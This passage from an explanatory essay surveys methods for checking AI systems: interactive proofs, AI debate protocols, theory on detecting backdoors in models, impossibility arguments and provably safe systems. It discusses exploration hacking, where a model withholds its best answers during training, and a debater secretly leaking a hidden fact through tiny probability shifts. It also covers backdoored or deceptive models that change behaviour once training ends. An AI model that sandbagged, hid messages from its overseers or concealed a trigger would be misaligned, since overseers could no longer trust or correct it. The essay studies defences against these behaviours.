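2. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier chose.
4. The verifier checks the reply against the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can compare the scrambled copy with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled copy is equally likely to have come from either one, so even an all-powerful cheating prover is right only half the time. Its chance of answering correctly in all of forty rounds is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 10¹².

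This is the same kind of protection as the one-time pad, with the same kind of limit. A prover that could read the verifier's memory would see the coin and pass every round.

### How far the method reaches

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains everything in NP and also problems that seem much harder, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A verifier with modest resources can therefore check answers that it probably could not compute itself in any practical amount of time.

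The proof turns a logical question into one about polynomials. Take the statement "x or y", where each of x and y is 0 (false) or 1 (true). Three of the four combinations make it true, but suppose a dishonest prover claims that all four do. On these values "x or y" equals x + y − xy, a formula that also has a value when x is, say, 7. The verifier replaces every result by its remainder on division by 101 and proceeds like this:

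1. The verifier asks for the sum of the formula over y = 0 and y = 1, written in terms of x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it sends something else, such as 2x + 1.
2. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and substitutes it for x. The prover's expression gives 15, and the true one gives 8. The prover now has to defend the number 15.
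3. The verifier asks for the formula at x = 7, written in terms of y. The true answer is 7 − 6y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 8. The prover needs 15, so it sends 7 + y.
4. The verifier draws another random number, say 5. The prover's expression gives 12. The verifier computes x + y − xy at x = 7 and y = 5, gets −23, which counts as 78, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover avoids detection only if the verifier draws the crossing point. The chance of that over both draws is below 2%, and replacing 101 with a larger prime makes it negligible. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations but adds only one round. Computing power doesn't help, because the prover must commit to each expression before the verifier draws the next number.

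Some protocols give up this protection for shorter conversations. Cryptographers call a protocol a proof if it is sound against every prover, and an argument if it is sound only against provers with bounded computing power. In 1992 Joe Kilian designed an argument in which the prover writes out a very long proof and sends only a short fingerprint of it. The verifier then asks to see a few random places in the proof, and the fingerprint stops the prover from changing the text in the meantime. A prover with enough computing power, however, could find a different text with the same fingerprint and cheat. Proofs and arguments differ as the one-time pad and RSA do, and only a proof protects a verifier who does not know how powerful the prover is.

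### Two machines and a human judge

The verifier in the polynomial example needed an exact formula. Nobody has a formula for whether a research plan is sound or a piece of advice is good, so AI developers rely on human judgement for these questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system's training rewards it for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

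In their example, one system, Alice, recommends Alaska for a holiday, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objections until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

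To study the limits of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. If a single system presents evidence, this judge can check answers to problems in NP. If Bob can reply to Alice, she wins only by making a statement he cannot rebut, and each further exchange lets the judge settle harder problems. With polynomially many turns and optimal play by both sides, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE.

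They illustrated this by counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. Alice must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this until one number remains:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
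| 76–88 | 3 | 2 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 |
| 86–88 | 1 | 0 |
| 86–87 | 1 | 0 |
| 87 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and that 87 is 3 × 29. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate needs about n halvings, while checking every number would take 2ⁿ tests.

Debate and interactive proofs can therefore settle the same class of problems, but debate suits human judges better. The polynomial method works only if the verifier can evaluate the formula at points like x = 7, which are neither true nor false. A person can judge whether a claim is true but can't evaluate it at x = 7. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues call it implausible that these methods could be adapted to human judgement, because the verifier would need to "read the code" that produces it. Debate needs only the judge's answers, and few of them. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026),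 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved that if debate can decide a problem, it can do so with a number of judge queries that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Bob, the honest one, needs it because he can point to the wrong half every time only if he knows how many primes are really in each range. The judge relies on an honest debater that can find the lie, whereas the verifier in an interactive proof catches a liar with its own random numbers.

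### Lies that nobody can find

The original protocol breaks down for real AI systems because their computing power is limited. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates among people. The researchers had improved the rules after finding several problems, but a dishonest debater could still build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

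For example, suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 15 were prime, for instance, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 4. Both debaters can run a reliable version of this test, so both know that Alice is lying. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob must challenge one range, but to know which one contains a factor, Bob would have to factor x, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. If Bob guesses, Alice can divide the chosen range again, and the chance that it still contains a factor falls tenfold with each round.

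In cryptography, a hardness assumption protects honest users from an attacker, but here it protects the liar. With unlimited computing power, Bob would factor x, so the failure appears only when the honest side knows there is an error but is too weak to find it.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The protocol for uncertain human judgements goes through the argument one bit at a time:

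1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob jointly produce a random number that neither controls, and this number and Alice's probability determine the bit.
3. Bob can stop the debate and claim that the stated probability is wrong. The judge then estimates that one probability from repeated human judgements and decides who is right.

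An honest debater can win this game in polynomial time, and the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, though it can still be enormous. With the constants for this protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a single dispute takes about 20 million judgements, even when a small change in the judgements changes the final probability by no more than the same amount. Those constants come from a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements. The larger problem is that somebody has to write the full argument. For a software project, the system would have to document how every piece of code works and why, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

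### Estimating instead of finding the error

A debater that cannot find an error can still say how likely one is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, made this the basis of a new protocol, in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob states a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to their possible answers.
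3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim.
4. At the last step a person judges the claim. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's probability was and whether Alice named the right direction.

Alice can also earn rewards along the way if Bob's estimates for the subclaims are inconsistent with his estimate for the claim above them. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches a mistake late still ends with a net gain.

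Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob assigns each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the error again in the next round, his estimate is off by only about 0.01. Alice cannot earn much, because Bob never claimed to know where the error was.

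This makes an honest Alice's task harder. Suppose a correct proof has 90 steps and Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If errors were independent, the whole proof would have only a 40% chance of being right, even though each estimate is off by just one percentage point. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend on every detail. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

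| Argument | What reverses the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the majority decides | 15 of the 60 are wrong | 4 |
| A proof has 90 steps, and all must be right | Any one step is wrong | 90 |

The main theorem guarantees a minimum reward for honesty against any Bob if Alice can find a ρ-stable argument and answer all its subclaims. If Alice often gives wrong answers, some Bob can push the average reward below that minimum, even if Alice's arguments are unstable and obfuscated. An unstable argument therefore makes the protocol reject some true answers, which is safer than accepting false ones. The first version of the theorem had a mistake involving conditional probabilities in its definition of stability. Three of the paper's six authors found it, and a July 2026 revision corrected it.

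The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists but gives developers no practical way to build one. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts with an estimator that considers all answers equally likely. Whenever a test built from Alice's own strategy can distinguish its estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to pass that test. After a limited number of adjustments no such test remains, and the list of adjustments gives a small program for Bob. But finding the tests requires knowing the true answers, which takes exponential time. The paper acknowledges that nobody can run this procedure, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that the exponential step is probably unavoidable and lists finding a proof or a counterexample as an open problem.

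Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The theorem bounds Bob's size at roughly

q × 2³q × n × d² / η²

where 2³q means 2 to the power 3q, q is the number of subclaims per step, n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds and η is the permitted error in the rewards. The size is a number of elementary operations, each of which may include running Alice once. Suppose each step is a majority vote over nine subclaims, ρ is 2 and the debate has ten rounds. To guarantee correct answers to more than 95% of questions, the formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ operations, before multiplying by n and an unstated constant. This is an upper limit on what Bob needs, and a much smaller estimator might be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that.

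The theorem allows Alice to come from any class of strategies, however powerful, because it measures Bob's work in runs of Alice. But the machine playing Bob must be at least as strong as Alice. Developers could meet this condition at each level of capability by building Bob from the same model as Alice and giving him more computing time. They would lose the guarantee if Alice had abilities that Bob lacked. By contrast, the verifier in the graph protocol needs no ally and never has to know how capable the prover is.

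### Arguments that survive an unlimited liar

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that works with a much weaker Bob. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on them, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the final subclaim.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have about a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob wins by pointing out that the result would reverse if she were wrong about a single paper. For other kinds of argument, Bob solves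 a standard optimization problem to calculate how often to pick each subclaim.

If ρ is 4, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/4 in each round, so at least 1/4ᵈ over d rounds. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss exposes a lie. With three rounds, about 190 debates are enough to catch a lie with 95% probability. With ten rounds, it takes about three million debates, each ending with a human judgement. Checking all 99¹⁰ subclaims would take nearly 10²⁰ human judgements.

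Unlike the guarantee for the estimator, this one holds for every individual question and any strategy Alice uses. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and he can be less capable than Alice. For arguments of this kind, the protocol recovers soundness against a liar of unlimited power, provided the final human judgement is correct.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses the judge only as a source of answers. Suppose Bob and the judge together put m questions to human judgement, and the argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels. Then some set of changed answers would reverse the conclusion, but Bob and the judge would notice the change with probability at most m/ρᵈ, so they need roughly ρᵈ questions. A proof with 99 essential steps at each level has ρ = 99, so they would need about as many questions as checking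 every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### From a game to a trained system

A theorem about the best way to play a game says little about a particular neural network until someone shows that the network plays that way. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving set out what else a developer would need in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, gives the four claims that the developer would have to defend:

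1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well.
3. The system behaves similarly once people are using it.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The theorems support the second claim, but the first depends on training, where theory offers little help. Learning theory can show that training approaches the best strategy when the problem is bowl-shaped, but neural network training problems are not. The prover-estimator theorem also assumes that Bob responds well to whatever Alice currently does, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

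A capable system might also keep training from reaching the best strategy by never giving its best answers, because training can reinforce only behaviour that the system produces. Researchers call this exploration hacking. UK AISI suggests testing for it by training one debater further while leaving the other unchanged. If the unchanged debater's results hardly fall, its opponent was probably not holding much back. The test could miss a system that also holds back during the extra training.

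Experiments have so far tested simpler versions of debate. In the 2018 paper, two systems argued about which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier, which judged the debate from those pixels alone. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, which makes the setting easier than a debate in words. According to Li and colleagues, later studies found some evidence that debate helps weaker language models judge the output of other models. They also note that Shao and colleagues used a debate-like method in 2025 to train models for mathematical reasoning at large scale, with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism. That shows the method can be practical in mathematics, where errors are unusually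 clear, but it doesn't test whether an honest debater can beat a capable liar on questions that people find hard to judge. UK AISI's 2025 research agenda still listed testing prover-estimator debate, with people or current AI systems, as future work.

Human error also weakens the second claim. Extra judges can correct random mistakes, but they don't help with questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards those questions. AISI asks whether an estimator could block such questions. One idea from its researchers is to assume that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, and have the protocol report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could reverse the answer. This assumption is weaker than assuming unbiased judgement, but developers would still have to decide how large the fraction might be.

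The theorems also don't cover questions whose answers the debaters can't establish. AISI warns that the current theorems would allow debate to produce anything on those questions. It would like a definition of honesty that requires a model to give its best guess, and hopes this would need less stability and computing power than correctness does.

### True answers and hidden purposes

A debater that reaches the right verdict every time can still choose how to argue for it. Holland, Zhu and Xue give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The honest debater can prove that it is by selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, though the debate isn't about the cause.

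They measured how much room this leaves in doubly-efficient debate. Alice works out each probability honestly, then shifts it very slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. If the shift is small enough, Bob doesn't successfully challenge it, and Alice wins about as often as before. The information that the judge's record reveals about the hidden fact is proportional to the number of steps times the square of the shift. In the least sensitive case that their constants cover, each probability can move by about 0.0004. Over about six million steps, such shifts could reveal a substantial part of the hidden fact, although no single step looks wrong.

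As a partial remedy, they also let Bob challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. In their analysis, an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose shifts are large enough for the longer check to detect wins less than 1%. Checking a hundred steps together can expose a steady shift about ten times smaller than Bob can challenge in a single step. The judge has to do more work, and the result covers only this way of passing on information, so it doesn't show that a debater has no other purpose.

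UK AISI still starts with honesty because many routes from a misaligned system to serious harm pass through deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm. That would be a safeguard if the system answered truthfully whenever it mattered. But the fourth claim of the safety case is only that the system answers truthfully "most of the time", which may leave a capable system free to choose which answers are wrong. The claim also covers only what the system says. A system trained to win debates has an incentive to tell the truth in them whatever its goals are, but neither soundness nor equilibrium determines what it will do when it can act without being asked.

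## Can a finished model be checked for hidden misbehaviour?

The verifier in an interactive proof sees only the prover's messages, but a developer who doubts a model's answers can inspect a complete copy of the model and run it on any input. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find an input that causes bad behaviour among so many possible inputs.

Cryptographic hardness can work against the overseer, as it did against the honest debater who could not factor a number. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can hide a planted behaviour from every efficient inspection. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, for some models, no efficient filter outside the model can catch every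 harmful exchange. Both theorems prove only that such models exist, so their importance for a particular model depends on whether training produces such models.

### A game of hidden triggers

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on the rest. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job than finding a backdoor in advance. Their defender examines one input as the model receives it and decides whether that input is a trigger. The models in their game answer only yes or no:

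1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a source of random inputs and an original model.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that source.
3. The attacker builds a second model that answers differently on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives the original model with an ordinary input or the second model with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

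The order of the steps matters because an attacker who saw the trigger before choosing the original model could choose one that already had a backdoor there, then remove the backdoor to produce the second model. The defender could not tell which of the two had been altered, however much computing power it had.

With the order as stated, a defender with unlimited computing power can win if the backdoor is rare enough. The defender draws a batch of random inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and uses only those answers to predict what the model should output on the input being checked. It repeats this with new batches and flags the input if most predictions differ from the model's actual answer. Most batches contain no input on which the suspect model and the original disagree, so the predictions reflect the original model.

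The defender's success depends on how flexible the class of possible models is. Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. Rules that accept every number above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts 3 and rejects 5. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, until it reaches one half.

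With the constants in the proof, a defender facing a class of VC dimension 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million has at least a 99.8% chance of winning, using batches of about 200,000 inputs. If the backdoor may affect one input in a hundred, the defender can only guess. The attacker takes 100 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, chooses a labelling at random and flips the trigger's label. This produces another equally likely labelling, so the defender cannot tell whether a label was flipped.

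A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game because the defender can trust more of the model's answers. A neural network's VC dimension grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For a model with a trillion parameters, the theorem therefore guarantees success only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a trillion. The defender's method also takes exponential time. A backdoor that rare has computational security at best, since the model's parameters contain the information that would reveal it.

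### Defenders with limited time

An efficient defender can still use the voting method if an efficient algorithm can almost always learn a close imitation of any model in the relevant class from examples. Every class that is efficiently learnable in this sense is therefore efficiently defendable.

No efficient defence works for all logic circuits of polynomial size. Christiano and colleagues proved this assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient obfuscator exists. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs it started from. With these tools, an attacker can keep any efficient defender from doing noticeably better than a coin flip. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so the result applies to them too. But Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to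 produce their construction, although a trained network may be obfuscated in a looser sense.

For some classes of functions, such as decision trees, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are random bit strings, one input in 2¹⁰ reaches a given leaf ten questions deep. The defender therefore only needs to count the questions to work out how rarely inputs reach a leaf.

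Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁶⁰. Any input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees also gets conflicting answers. For these inputs to be that rare, the trigger's two paths must include at least 60 questions in total, so one path must have at least 30. Fewer than one random input in a million goes that deep in the original tree. A defender that sees 30 or more questions has therefore almost certainly caught the backdoor after running the tree only once.

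Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the model reaches its answer. They did not find a natural class of models that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees don't settle the question, because a defender who holds the tree can choose which inputs to try, and an efficient algorithm can learn the tree that way. Their 2024 paper contains an artificial example built from random functions. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot find one that nearly matches the original. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists finding a natural example as a central open problem.

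One candidate is the class of Boolean formulas, which combine bits with "and", "or" and "not". Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them all. Thomas Read found an obstacle to defending them. He constructed a formula that differs from a much simpler one on exactly one input, the trigger. With 20 bits, that is one input in about a million. Yet on random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of incoming values at least an eighth of the time, so checking the gates one by one reveals nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula exposes a component that is almost never true except on the trigger, which suggests that a successful defence might have to rewrite a model before examining it.

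The missing example matters because a deceptive AI system resembles a model with a backdoor whose trigger is some sign that training is over. A defence that imitates the suspect model relies on learning, which also produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might instead detect the part of the model that recognizes the end of training.

The comparison is loose in two ways. The trigger in the game is chosen at random, but a deceptive model's trigger need not be, so the guarantees don't carry over to it. The game's defender also sees only the finished model, while a developer has the advantage of being able to record all of training. In the circuit proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the original model could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues wanted research on games that give the defender this kind of information.

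### What Rice's theorem rules out

A broader objection is that no algorithm could ever check a program's behaviour. It rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in the 1950s. The theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print SOUTH. If one could, it could also tell whether any program eventually stops. Disabling a program's printing and adding a final instruction to print SOUTH gives a new program that prints SOUTH exactly when the original stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

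The theorem rules out a single checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. It doesn't prevent someone from writing a particular program together with a proof that it has the property. For example, if a programming language only allows loops that repeat a fixed number of times, every program in it stops, and we can know this without solving the halting problem. Compilers for some other languages reject any program they can't show to be free of certain memory errors, including some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite.

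AI developers don't write a model's parameters in this way. Training selects parameters for their score on a task, regardless of how easy it is to prove anything about the resulting model. Developers could avoid the problem in the same way only by changing training to produce a proof along with the model, and nobody knows how to do that for alignment.

A trained network of fixed size that accepts inputs of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. Rice's theorem therefore does not show that checking such a network is impossible. For the network alone, the obstacle is the amount of computation, since there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Undecidability becomes relevant when a model runs inside a larger system with no limit on its memory or running time.

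### Which models do the impossibility theorems cover?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that five kinds of mathematical barrier make it impossible to guarantee alignment. The computational barrier is a theorem about policies, which are rules that turn inputs into outputs. It states that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. The proof turns each formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is always true.

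The theorem therefore covers any class of models flexible enough to contain those policies. Large neural networks are one such class, and trained models belong to it. But the hard cases are policies made from hard formulas, and the proof doesn't show that training produces anything like them.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This argument confuses the worst input for a given model, which such a search would find, with the worst model for a given checker, which is what the theorem concerns. The argument would be stronger if a system could shape its own parameters to resist inspection. That may be possible, but the theorem doesn't address it.

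The theorem also applies to tolerances above zero, but only those smaller than the lowest error rate an unsafe policy could have, so a policy must still be perfect to meet them. Ordinary testing can support weaker claims. Three million random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that a model fails less than one time in a million, provided that the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

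Yao's geometric barrier is the claim that robustly safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, so training would almost never find one. Yao argues that a small change in parameters can move a network across the boundary between safe and unsafe, and that this boundary is infinitely thin. This doesn't show that the safe settings have zero volume, because an infinitely thin boundary can surround a large region.

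Suppose a network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by one parameter and adds another, and counts as safe if the output stays below 1. Every setting with both parameters between 0 and 0.4 is safe, since the output is at most 0.8, and those settings fill a square. The theorem is about standard ReLU networks, which include this one, so the claim is false as stated. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies, or about 186, met the safety threshold. In any case, random sampling is a poor model of training, because training finds networks that can write English and random parameters almost never produce one.

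*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a more careful case, claiming, among other things, that verifying alignment faces computational limits. It cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It also cites Agarwal's finding that checking alignment properties over all possible inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program.

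Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but argues that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. This is true of a model's inputs, since a guarantee that excluded rare inputs would miss a backdoor. But one checker need not work for every model, because a developer needs a guarantee only for the model it intends to release and can discard a model that can't be checked. Katz and colleagues also built a program that verified some properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but those networks had only a few hundred units each, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. The theorems cover a class that includes trained models, but nobody has shown whether trained models are among its hard cases.

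Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails elsewhere, and Großmann attributes a similar result to Agarwal. This limit on testing applies more directly to real systems, because a model that can tell a test from real use may become such a policy through training, without a cryptographer building it. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

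### Do surprising behaviours always have a reason?

Worst-case theorems do not settle whether a typical model hides its behaviour. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work on backdoors, have tried to state that question precisely. They started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

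Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this to reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of the same length and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. A circuit that behaved randomly would produce about a thousand matches, and its chance of producing none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has no matches, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

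The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is an efficient verifier that reads a circuit and a short string of advice, with two properties:

- For every circuit that has no matches, some advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the second figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every instance of an NP problem that has no solution would then have a short proof of that fact, which most complexity theorists doubt. The 99% allows the verifier some mistakes, so the advice can be strong evidence instead of a proof. Checking for matches is coNP-hard for arbitrary circuits but trivial for the circuit that flips every bit. If the conjecture is true, every circuit without matches has some structure that a verifier could use, even if it is much harder to see than in the bit-flipping circuit.

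A neural network that performs well is very unlikely to arise by chance. If a version of the computational no-coincidence conjecture held for neural networks, a rare behaviour would leave a detectable trace in the parameters. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes testing this on networks with random parameters, where the coincidence is that no input in a chosen set produces an output whose numbers are all negative.

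This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson showed when that happens in deep, very wide networks, using an approximation that ignores some small effects of width. The function that each unit applies to its total must be nonlinear and average zero over normally distributed totals. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so different inputs give more and more similar outputs as layers are added. Subtracting that average corrects this. If the conjecture is false, Dunbar and Aaronson would expect inscrutable circuits to be common enough to appear inside AI models. But even a proof for random networks wouldn't cover trained ones.

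The conjecture remains open in 2026. ARC suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that by chance have no matches. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work.

The conjecture is only that good advice exists, and a developer would also have to find it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes an explaining algorithm that runs alongside training, takes no more computing time than training does, and records structure as it forms. The explanation would be written for another algorithm, and people might not understand it.

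Suppose an analysis of the model showed that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability would be 10⁻¹⁸, which a developer could estimate from about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an estimator that outperforms sampling on average over random networks of one simple kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues for watching training because obfuscation could, in the worst case, make an inspector who saw only the finished parameters fail completely. It also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice for an estimator.

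In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director calls it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one for a neural network is practical. The director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

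## Can proofs about a model's surroundings replace proofs about its goals?

Developers who cannot explain what a neural network is doing may still understand the ordinary software and machinery through which it acts. A bank can stop customers from withdrawing more than they have without knowing what they want. Several research groups hope to protect people from AI systems in a similar way, by proving that certain actions are impossible whatever the system is trying to do.

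### Proofs that any intelligence must respect

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this case in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. They also relied on the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Metamath, a system for writing mathematical proofs, has a checker of about 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as they kept control of the checker and of the specification, a formal statement of what the program must and must not do. Their plan has three steps:

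1. An AI discovers a useful algorithm, usually by training a neural network.
2. An AI rewrites the algorithm as ordinary code with an attached proof that it meets the specification. George Necula proposed such proof-carrying code in the 1990s.
3. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any code that lacks one.

Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable contracts" would extend the third step to physical devices. A drone, a chip factory or a DNA synthesizer would check a formal rule before each action, and other contracts would control who may change the rules.

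Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so the finished system would generally contain none. This makes the second step, converting what a network has learned into code, difficult. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket but not one for recognizing her mother. Similarly, an AI that could turn only some of its knowledge into code would lose abilities in the conversion. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that full conversion might require an AI with human-level general intelligence, and some researchers think waiting until then would be too late.

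They also argued that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They concluded that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is correct in principle for a fully described machine with finitely many states. But the proof could be too long for anyone to write, so a developer's failure to find one doesn't show that a flaw exists. A flaw can also exist but be too hard to exploit. For example, an adversary could break any cipher with a 128-bit key by guessing the key, but is extremely unlikely to guess correctly.

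### Adding a model of the world

A proof about code doesn't show what the code will do to people or to a power grid. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a broader framework with three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
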